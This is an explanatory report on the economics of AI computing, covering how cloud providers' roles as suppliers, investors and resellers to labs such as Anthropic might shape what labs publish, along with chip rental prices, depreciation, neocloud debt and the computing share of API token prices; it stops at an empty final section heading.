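# Cloud providers' incentives in the AI computing market and their effect on what AI firms publish and promote

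## Who sells computing power for AI, and who buys it?

Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models rent the computers those models run on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, get nearly all of their computing power from cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines inside. A few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also own shares in AI developers, sell those developers' models to their own customers and build models themselves. The question for this report is whether these ties change what AI firms publish, which abilities they promote and what they say about risk.

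Companies that develop the most capable models are called "labs", even when they serve a billion people. Labs do their computing on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. In training, accelerators process enormous amounts of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both need the same scarce capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, so a lab that uses more chips to serve customers has fewer for its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for inference and half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much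 AI computing exists and who has it.

On the selling side, a hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud providers, and a neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out accelerators. Ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Meta and Oracle count as hyperscalers in that figure. Many people use the word only for the other three.)

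### One request, from the user to the data centre

Suppose an insurer uses Claude to summarise claims. Its software sends each claim through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. The insurer pays per token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, with one price for the text it sends and another for the text it gets back. The claim goes to a group of accelerators in a data centre that, in this example, belongs to Amazon. The accelerators hold the model in memory and compute the summary one token at a time, so a longer summary occupies them for longer.

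The money takes the same path. The insurer pays Anthropic for tokens, and Anthropic pays Amazon for the accelerators under a multi-year contract. Amazon pays for the building, the electricity and the chips. A good part of the money ends up with Nvidia if the chips are Nvidia GPUs, but if they are Trainium, Amazon keeps much of what would have been Nvidia's profit.

Company accounts do not show directly how much of the insurer's payment covers computing. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for a planned stock-market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). These ratios cover the whole company, however, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's computing expenses in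 2025 to research and training.

The insurer could also order Claude through Amazon's cloud, where it may already buy storage and databases. Amazon then collects the payment and keeps part of it as a resale fee. Labs record such sales differently. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic books the whole price as revenue, pays for the computing and lists the cloud provider's share as an expense. Under OpenAI's older arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI booked 20% of what customers paid for its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft paid for the computing. Since the two renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales. The same customer spending can therefore add much more to one lab's reported revenue than to another's.

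### Four roles for one cloud provider

Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor, reseller and competitor. It rents accelerators to Anthropic, whose minimum commitment is $110.0 billion through April 2036 (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). It is projected to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing, compared with 13.7% for Google (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). It also offers Claude to its own cloud customers, and cloud marketplaces as a group brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Amazon develops its own large models too, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) rates that effort as less mature than Google's or Meta's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's customers, buying its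 models for their own use or for their products (Zinner, 2026).

These roles give Amazon incentives that sometimes conflict. As a shareholder, it gains when Anthropic's value rises, but as a competitor, it may lose from the same success. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic needs more chips, wherever the demand comes from. As a reseller, it would rather have customers buy through its platform than from Anthropic directly. It is therefore not obvious from these incentives alone what Amazon would want Anthropic to say in public.

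Buyers and sellers also differ greatly in size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's supply commitments with each supplier's revenue. The commitments equal about 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet. By Zinner's account, computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's own revenue in the first half of 2026. Losing the contract would have little effect on Amazon's revenue, but Anthropic could not easily do without Amazon. Dependence is more mutual with smaller suppliers, since the same comparison gives 39% for Akamai, which runs a worldwide network of servers, and 63% for SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors also put the recorded value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue. Comparing an asset's value with a year's sales is imprecise, but it suggests that Amazon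 has far more at stake in Anthropic's valuation than in its payments for computing.

Other suppliers have fewer or different roles in their relationships with AI firms. CoreWeave is mainly a supplier. SpaceX is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor, because it now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and has absorbed xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a division of Google. It doesn't rent computing power from another company, so it pays no outside company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that this and the lower cost of TPUs bring DeepMind's computing costs to less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips. Google's managers divide the company's accelerators among DeepMind, other Google products and paying cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google would not need a contract or a shareholding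 to influence what DeepMind publishes, because it employs the researchers.

### How much of the world's AI computing the labs use

AI labs probably did not dominate the use of AI computing power at the end of 2025, though they dominate the news about it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is a widely used GPU that serves as the unit of measurement, so an accelerator rated for twice as many basic operations per second counts as two.

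Cloud providers need time to install the chips they buy. Assuming a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025; assuming two quarters, about 12 million were. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the total depending on the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had perhaps 20% to 30%, and those three plus the labs inside Google and Meta probably had less than half. Likely users of the rest include smaller model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

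The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. The mix affects the estimate because an Nvidia GB200 chip draws about 1.4 times the power of an H100 but counts as 2.5 H100s. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power method.

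The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. Axios reported that OpenAI was then presenting its own capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's. Epoch AI notes the possible bias and widens its range to allow for it. The memo also implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

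DeepMind's share takes the most guesswork. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's AI computing served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to answer business customers, and that DeepMind used 57% of the internal half. Averaging the two gives DeepMind 46% (plausibly 32% to 67%) of the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents Google had running.

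In September 2026 Epoch AI published figures for all five labs, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. The share may therefore not be under half, though slower installation would also lower the figures for Google and Meta, which would bring the share back down somewhat. Epoch AI called the May estimates "more tentative than our standard data work".

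They are also a year old, and this market changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a joint share of 20% and both kept growing that much faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, not a forecast, but it seems reasonable to expect their share to rise. Cloud providers had plenty of other customers at the end of 2025, but the more these two labs grow relative to everyone else, the more a cloud provider's income depends on them.

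### From an incentive to a changed record

An argument that cloud providers shape what AI firms publish must establish three things. First, a provider gains if a particular statement is published or left out. Second, the provider can grant, withhold or order something that matters to the people who write and approve the statement. Third, this influence leads a lab to publish or leave out something it otherwise would not have.

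Suppose a lab reports that its model solves more problems when it writes out longer reasoning before it answers. Longer reasoning uses more tokens and more accelerator time, which could bring the lab's cloud provider more rent, depending on their contract. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Zinner describes them, require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Under such terms, extra tokens need not bring the provider more rent until the lab has used the capacity it already has to pay for, though they could bring it resale fees.

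Even if a cloud provider has an incentive to influence an AI firm's report, it may not be able to. The shares that Anthropic's business partners hold generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so Amazon has less control than its 14.7% stake suggests. Control over access to chips and customers seems a more likely source of influence. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing. Anthropic also noted there that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate capacity and how hard they promote its models. This is decent evidence that providers have this influence but poor evidence that any has used it, because companies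 list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning concerns chips and sales, not research papers.

Outsiders see only part of these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both parties name in their filings. A shareholding and a cloud contract with the same company counted as two ties. The gaps aren't necessarily suspicious, since a giant company may not have to report a small contract, but they limit what anyone can establish from public documents about means of influence.

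Even if the provider had both the incentive and the means to influence the report, the lab might have published exactly the same one without the tie. The finding may be true, and the lab also charges by the token, so it has its own reason to publicise it. Nobody can directly observe what the lab would have written without the tie. Researchers can instead compare labs with different ties, compare the same lab before and after a contract, or look for internal messages in which someone asks for a change. Such messages would be the most convincing evidence, but their absence would not rule out influence, because a lab's staff might hold back unasked if they guessed what a large supplier would dislike.

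A change in what a lab publishes also doesn't prove that its cloud provider influenced it. A lab that starts publishing less about how it trains its models may be keeping its methods from competitors, which it would do even if it owned every chip it used.

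## How does renting out AI chips make money?

A cloud provider pays most of the cost of renting out an AI chip before any customer uses it. It has to buy the chip, the server that holds it, the network that connects it to thousands of others, and a share of a building with enough electrical power. It then earns the money back by renting the chip by the hour, which it can do only while customers still want that chip.

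### The break-even rent

The lowest hourly rent at which the owner covers its costs is:

break-even rent = (P × a / 8,760 + o) / u

P is the chip's purchase cost, including its share of the server, network and building. The yearly capital charge, a, is the fraction of P that the owner must collect each year to recover the purchase cost and earn a return by the end of the chip's life. A year has 8,760 hours. The hourly running cost, o, includes electricity, cooling and repairs, and u is the share of hours when someone rents the chip. Dividing by u spreads the cost of idle hours over the rented ones.

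The capital charge works like a mortgage payment. If investors and lenders require a yearly return r and the chip lasts n years, the yearly charge as a fraction of the purchase cost is a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At 10% over five years this is 0.264, so the owner needs 26.4% of the purchase cost every year, compared with 20% if investors and lenders required no return.

For example, a chip with P = $40,000 and o = $0.40 has a capital charge of $10,552 a year, or $1.20 an hour. Running costs bring the total to $1.60 an hour. The table shows how the break-even rent changes with the other assumptions.

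| Life | Cost of capital | Share of hours rented | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 80% | $2.01 |
| 5 years | 10% | 50% | $3.21 |
| 3 years | 10% | 80% | $2.80 |
| 6 years | 10% | 80% | $1.81 |
| 5 years | 5% | 80% | $1.82 |

Idle hours hurt profits the most here, followed by a short chip life. Cheaper capital helps less, though saving 19 cents an hour matters when margins are thin.

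The $40,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for an H100. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, gives $25,000 to $35,000 for the card alone in July 2026. An assumption of $40,000 would be too low for the newer B200, which cost about that much without a server or building in late 2025, according to Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor newsletter. The formula also assumes constant rent and no resale value. If rents fall as a chip ages, the owner has to earn more than the break-even figure in the early years.

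### What has happened to rents since 2023

An hour of H100 time has no single price. Most capacity is rented through private contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also sells price data and helps labs find chips to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market. Customers who rent by the hour pay a posted price, which providers keep fixed for long periods and change when their machines are full or too many are idle. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more.

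SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of rental prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily. SemiAnalysis also surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contract prices. The table below shows both series for the H100, with the contract column giving the middle half of the survey prices.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
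|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

H100 rents began a long fall when chips ordered during the 2023 shortage arrived. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an essay in a newsletter for AI engineers, rents stayed above $4.70 an hour for most of 2023 unless the customer paid a large sum up front. By early 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. By that August, buyers could rent a small number of H100s at auction for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour each. Nvidia's marketing had projected $4 an hour for four years.

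One-year contracts for H100s rose from a low of about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became widely available, because Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise first to freely downloadable models and growing inference, and then to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a chat does. Supply also tightened as memory prices soared in January, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some cloud providers delayed or dropped new installations. Labs also renewed their contracts for old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

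The composite index barely moved during that rise. SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often lag the contract market, so an index that relies heavily on them can reflect a change in direction months late.

Rents kept climbing for most of 2026. On 7 September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, up 22% in a month. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The B200 had cost $2.31 on the same index in early March, according to the investor Tunguz. By early December it had reached $8.92 (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*). SemiAnalysis's B200 index rose more slowly over the last three months of that climb, from $5.52 to $6.62, so by December Ornn's price was about a third higher.

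Some sellers were nevertheless struggling by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic handed back some capacity. New restrictions on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips also freed machines. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated the returning capacity at perhaps one gigawatt, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. Ornn recorded one small drop in on-demand rents when the restrictions began, and Silicon Data, another index firm, found no effect on demand.

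SpaceX's reduced price was still above Ornn's average for a B200, so the cut may show only that SpaceX had been asking too much. But a fall in demand would probably show up late in the indexes, so a few weeks of data can't rule one out.

### How long do chips keep their value?

Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. A $40,000 chip costs $6,667 a year on a six-year schedule and $13,333 on a three-year one. The company pays the same amount either way, but the longer schedule raises reported profit by $6,667 per chip in each of the first three years. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their earnings this way.

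The first two years of rental data supported him. The composite H100 index fell by more than half between late 2023 and late 2025. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median posted rent for its oldest group of chips falling from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Older chips can also be expected to lose value because newer ones produce more for the same rent. Temple 8 estimates that a B200 produces about 12,300 tokens a second, roughly four times the H100's 3,000. At Ornn's September prices, the B200 cost only about twice as much to rent, so each token from an H100 cost about twice as much as one from a B200. Customers accept that when they can't get a B200, but if B200s were plentiful, the H100's rent would have to fall by about half to compete on this kind of work.

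The evidence from 2026 favours the other side. The H100 went on sale in September 2022, and four years later its rent was rising. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, some of them for another four years. The median rent for Sarı's middle group, chips from 2020 to 2023, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 while the oldest group's fell, though the mix of listings behind these medians changes from month to month. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company's computing equipment was durable, productive and in high demand from renters. Huang was selling chips and Burry had money riding on a bet, so the rents are better evidence than either man's opinion.

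As a rough test of whether renting pays off, suppose the owner of the $40,000 chip from the example rented it out on three consecutive one-year contracts, signed in early 2024, early 2025 and March 2026. The prices are the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for each date: $2.80, $1.95 and $2.35 an hour. After running costs, the owner would collect about $51,700 by early 2027. That would cover the purchase and a 10% yearly return, with around $3,200 left over in 2024 money. If the chip sat idle between customers a fifth of the time, the owner would still fall short of covering both, by 18% of the purchase cost.

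A three-year life therefore looks too pessimistic for the H100, at least for owners who kept it rented. Six years is harder to judge, because no H100 will be that old until late 2028 and recent H100 rents come from a shortage. The chips in Sarı's oldest group still earn more than the $0.40 running cost in the example, so a chip can stay in use for more than six years. But a rent of $1.06 would never have paid for a new chip. A six-year schedule's assumption that a chip loses the same amount of value every year may be a bigger weakness than its length.

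### Neoclouds live on borrowed money

CoreWeave is growing extremely fast and losing money. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, takes these figures from its results for the third quarter of 2026:

| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest costs | $846 million |
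| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of September | $46.9 billion |
| Backlog (contracted future revenue) | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave made a small profit from renting out its chips, but its interest expense was four times that profit. It plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue for the year. The company has plenty of orders, with a backlog equal to about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its risk is that it has to borrow at today's interest rates to buy the chips now, while customers pay over many years.

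The interest a neocloud pays depends largely on who has promised to rent its chips. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, another SemiAnalysis report, compare two CoreWeave debts. Its ordinary bonds yielded about 10%, while a loan backed by a contract with Meta cost 5.9%, against about 5.0% on Meta's own bonds. The lender was in effect lending to Meta and charging an extra 0.9 percentage points for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. In the report's model of a typical project, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. The gap between the two kinds of debt has probably widened since, because by November CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a loan tied to customer contracts, about half the yield on its riskiest bonds.

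Lenders typically advance 70% to 80% of the cost of the chips. They want the project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its interest and repayments, and until recently they would lend only against a long contract with a financially strong customer. Labs and startups often lack the credit rating for that, but a hyperscaler can sign the contract with the neocloud and pass the capacity on to a lab for a share of the revenue. When demand exceeds supply, neoclouds can also ask customers for money upfront. Nishball and colleagues report that some demanded up to the full value of a one-year contract in advance, which in some cases was enough to pay for the whole cluster.

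Nvidia has begun to guarantee rents as well. It promises for six years to rent the chips itself at a set price if no one else will, and it takes part of any rent above that price. In one illustrative case, a neocloud rents out a GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, for $6.75 an hour in the first year, when the guaranteed price is $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The guaranteed price falls over time and averages $2.36. A neocloud that had to rely on it would break even or make a small loss, but could still repay its lenders.

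These guarantees have reached up to $118 billion, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). They help Nvidia sell chips to buyers who could not otherwise borrow, but if rents collapsed, Nvidia would owe rent on many of its own chips just as new orders dried up.

中财网 also reports that at current rents a cloud provider recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months, which seems to be the best case. Nine months of uninterrupted rent at $8.92 an hour is about $58,600, which could plausibly pay for a B200 and its share of a server. But most capacity isn't rented at that price. Nishball and colleagues give about $4.00 an hour for a six-year fixed contract on a GB300. At that rate, earning the same sum takes 20 months, before subtracting running costs.

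### Hyperscalers can afford to wait

The largest cloud providers are in a much stronger position than neoclouds when they buy the same chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other large businesses to pay for them, and until recently hyperscalers funded most of their construction from their own cash. Oracle, Meta and Google have since turned to borrowing, but at far lower rates than a neocloud pays. Hyperscalers can also sell storage and databases to customers who rent chips, and they can use idle chips for their own products, while CoreWeave earns nothing from an unrented chip to offset its cost.

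In April 2026 the news site Parameter estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, or $1.9 billion a day. CoreWeave's budget is about a twentieth of that.

Nishball and colleagues expect the industry's yearly spending on AI equipment and data centres to pass $2 trillion in 2028, with more than $7 trillion of debt outstanding by 2029. Their firm sells advice to lenders, and the forecast assumes that demand keeps growing, so it is a better guide to the industry's ambitions than to its future spending. If the money is spent, many more companies will have to repay loans with income from renting out AI chips.

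### Why Amazon and Google want labs on their own chips

The purchase cost, P, of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's profit. Amazon and Google avoid paying most of that profit when they use their own chips, Trainium and the TPU. Suppose an in-house chip did the same work as the $40,000 chip in the example but cost its owner $25,000. That figure is invented, since neither company publishes its costs per chip. The break-even rent at 80% use would fall from $2.01 to $1.44 an hour. At a rent of $2.35, the owner's margin would rise from 34 cents an hour to 91 cents. The owner could keep the difference, or give part of it to a lab as a discount and still earn more than it would from an Nvidia chip.

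Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million, so large orders greatly lower the design cost per chip, and few customers other than labs can place them. Labs also have engineers who can adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip, while smaller customers are more likely to want the Nvidia GPUs that their software already runs on. A lab that trains a leading model on Trainium also shows those customers that the chip is capable of such work.

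In-house chips also protect cloud providers from price competition. Sarı tracks 75 companies that rent out GPUs, and competition from them limits what Amazon can charge for an H100. A lab that has rewritten its software for Trainium, Amazon's own chip, has fewer alternatives. Amazon also depends more on that lab, because it would have a harder time finding another customer for a hundred thousand Trainium chips than for the same number of H100s. Amazon and Google therefore have more reason to keep a lab that uses their own chips than one that rents Nvidia's.

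### After the chips are bought

The break-even rent matters most before the purchase. Afterwards, the $40,000 is spent whether or not anyone rents the chip, so the owner is better off accepting any rent above the extra cost of running it. In the example, that cost is at most $0.40 an hour. A rent of $1.50 would lose money over the chip's life, but leaving the chip idle would lose more. Owners are therefore likely to cut prices in a glut rather than switch machines off, and SpaceX could reasonably accept $11 after asking for $15.50.

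Small changes in how much of the time chips are rented add up across a large fleet. An owner of 100,000 chips who charges $2.35 an hour for each would bring in about $206 million more by renting them for an extra tenth of the year, with little added cost. Once the chips are bought, the owner gains from anything that keeps them rented, including a popular new model, software that uses more tokens, or a general belief among businesses that they need more AI.

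Tunguz found that every major model release between September 2025 and April 2026 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents. The pattern fits this reasoning, but labs release models so often that some of the overlap could be chance, and server shortages were raising rents in the same months.

Long contracts delay the effect of changes in demand on the chip owner's income, because the customer owes minimum payments until the contract ends. Provided the customer can pay, the owner's income is safe until then, so the owner cares mostly about the customer's finances and whether it will renew or order more. A shortage further weakens the owner's incentive to encourage demand, since a provider with a waiting list has few idle chips to rent out, although extra demand can let it charge more when contracts come up for renewal.

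Neither protection is certain to last. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that businesses' use of AI surged in 2026, but growth in their spending slowed sharply because tokens became cheaper. Chip rents, he reports, rose over the same period. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI startups had committed to more machines than they could use. Startups that rent out their spare machines compete with the cloud providers they rent from.

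## How much of an API price pays for computing?

A lab pays for servers by the hour and sells tokens by the million, so the computing cost of a token depends on what a server costs and how many tokens it produces:

cost per million tokens = H / (0.0036 × R)

H is the server's hourly cost in dollars, and R is its output in tokens per second. Multiplying R by 0.0036 converts it to millions of tokens per hour. A server with eight H100s costs $20 an hour if each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, a little above the one-year contract price in March 2026. At 10,000 tokens a second, the server produces 36 million tokens an hour at a cost of $0.56 per million. If output falls to 2,000 tokens a second, it produces 7.2 million an hour and the cost rises to $2.78 per million.

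Anyone can look up the rent. The output is much harder to know from outside, and it varies far more.

### What decides how many tokens a server produces

To write a token, the accelerators have to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. But one reading can serve many users' requests at once, so hosts process requests in groups, which is called batching. Long conversations are expensive because the server also stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation and has to read them again for each new token it writes.

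Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model whose design Meta published, gives realistic sizes. At one byte per parameter, its 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes, and each token of a conversation adds about a third of a megabyte. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes and can read about 26,800 gigabytes a second. If reading from memory were the only limit, the $20 server would perform like this:

| Requests served at once | Length of each conversation | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
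|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 tokens | 379 | $14.65 |
| 64 | 2,000 tokens | 15,300 | $0.36 |
| 17 | 100,000 tokens | 727 | $7.65 |

Serving 64 users together cuts the cost by a factor of forty, though each user's reply arrives a little over a third more slowly. Seventeen very long conversations nearly fill the server's memory, and it then spends most of its time rereading them. Real servers do worse than these best-case figures.

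Input tokens cost less than output tokens because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports that each server at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, handled about 73,700 tokens a second when reading prompts and 14,800 when writing answers, a ratio of five to one. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same price ratio when Anthropic launched it in November 2025, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

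Caching lowers the cost of input further. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the host can keep the intermediate results and skip most of the work next time. More than half of DeepSeek's input tokens came from its cache, and DeepSeek charged about a quarter of the normal input price for them. The reading speed above includes these cached tokens.

Larger models take longer to read from memory and leave less memory for conversations. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses them all.

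Idle hours raise the cost of a token just as they raise the break-even rent. In the first example, a server that is busy half the time produces tokens at $1.11 per million instead of $0.56. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training, which a company that only hosts models can't do.

### Prices compared with costs

Price and cost are easiest to compare for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because several hosts sell the same model and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. In early 2025, Together AI and Fireworks charged $0.88 and $0.90 per million output tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size and design as the one in the table. One-year H100 contracts then cost about $1.95 an hour, which lowers the table's best case to $0.28 per million tokens. A host whose servers stood idle half the time would have paid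 $0.57. Computing therefore accounted for about a third to two thirds of the price, and probably more, since no host reaches the best case.

Competition doesn't always bring prices that close to cost. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while some American hosts initially charged $7 or $8 for the same model. At DeepSeek's measured speed and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, generating a million output tokens would cost about $0.30. The American hosts may have run R1 much less efficiently at first, or customers may have been willing to pay extra to keep their data out of China.

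DeepSeek published theoretical accounts for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours, the models ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight GPUs each, which cost $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 in revenue, leaving a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue.

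DeepSeek acknowledged that it never collected that sum, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. The accounts also left out training, research and salaries. These omissions matter more than the assumed rent of $2. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 for an H100, which is close to the chip DeepSeek used, the theoretical margin would still have been 75% of revenue. The number of paying users matters much more than the rent, although DeepSeek needed to collect only about 16% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent it assumed.

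Outside estimates are much weaker for closed models such as Claude and GPT, because the labs don't publish the models' sizes or speeds. If Opus 4.5 had cost as little to serve as R1, Anthropic's $25 price would have been about eighty times the computing cost. Opus probably costs a good deal more to run than R1, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

### Cheaper tokens, and more of them

Token prices have fallen much faster for a fixed level of ability than for the best models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a standard test had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, cost $60 per million output tokens at launch, and Opus 4.5 cost $25 two and a half years later.

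Prices can fall while chip rents rise, as happened in 2026, because R in the formula can grow faster than H. R&D World, a trade magazine, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner expects providers to keep much of the saving. It also estimates that AI agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If a token's price fell by 90% and a task took ten times as many tokens, the customer's bill would not change.

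The price of a token is also a poor guide to what a finished task costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), a report for investors, compares models on a typical business task at a fixed standard of quality. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models per token, finished the task for about $2.56. The cheapest model per token cost $5.83, because it failed more often and PitchBook counted the human time spent on each failure. The ranking depends on what that time is worth, so a customer who can check failures automatically might get the opposite result. Still, the comparison helps explain how Anthropic can charge far more than the cost of computing while rivals cut prices. PitchBook judges that Meta, which earns its money from advertising, prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost.

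### What Anthropic spends on computing

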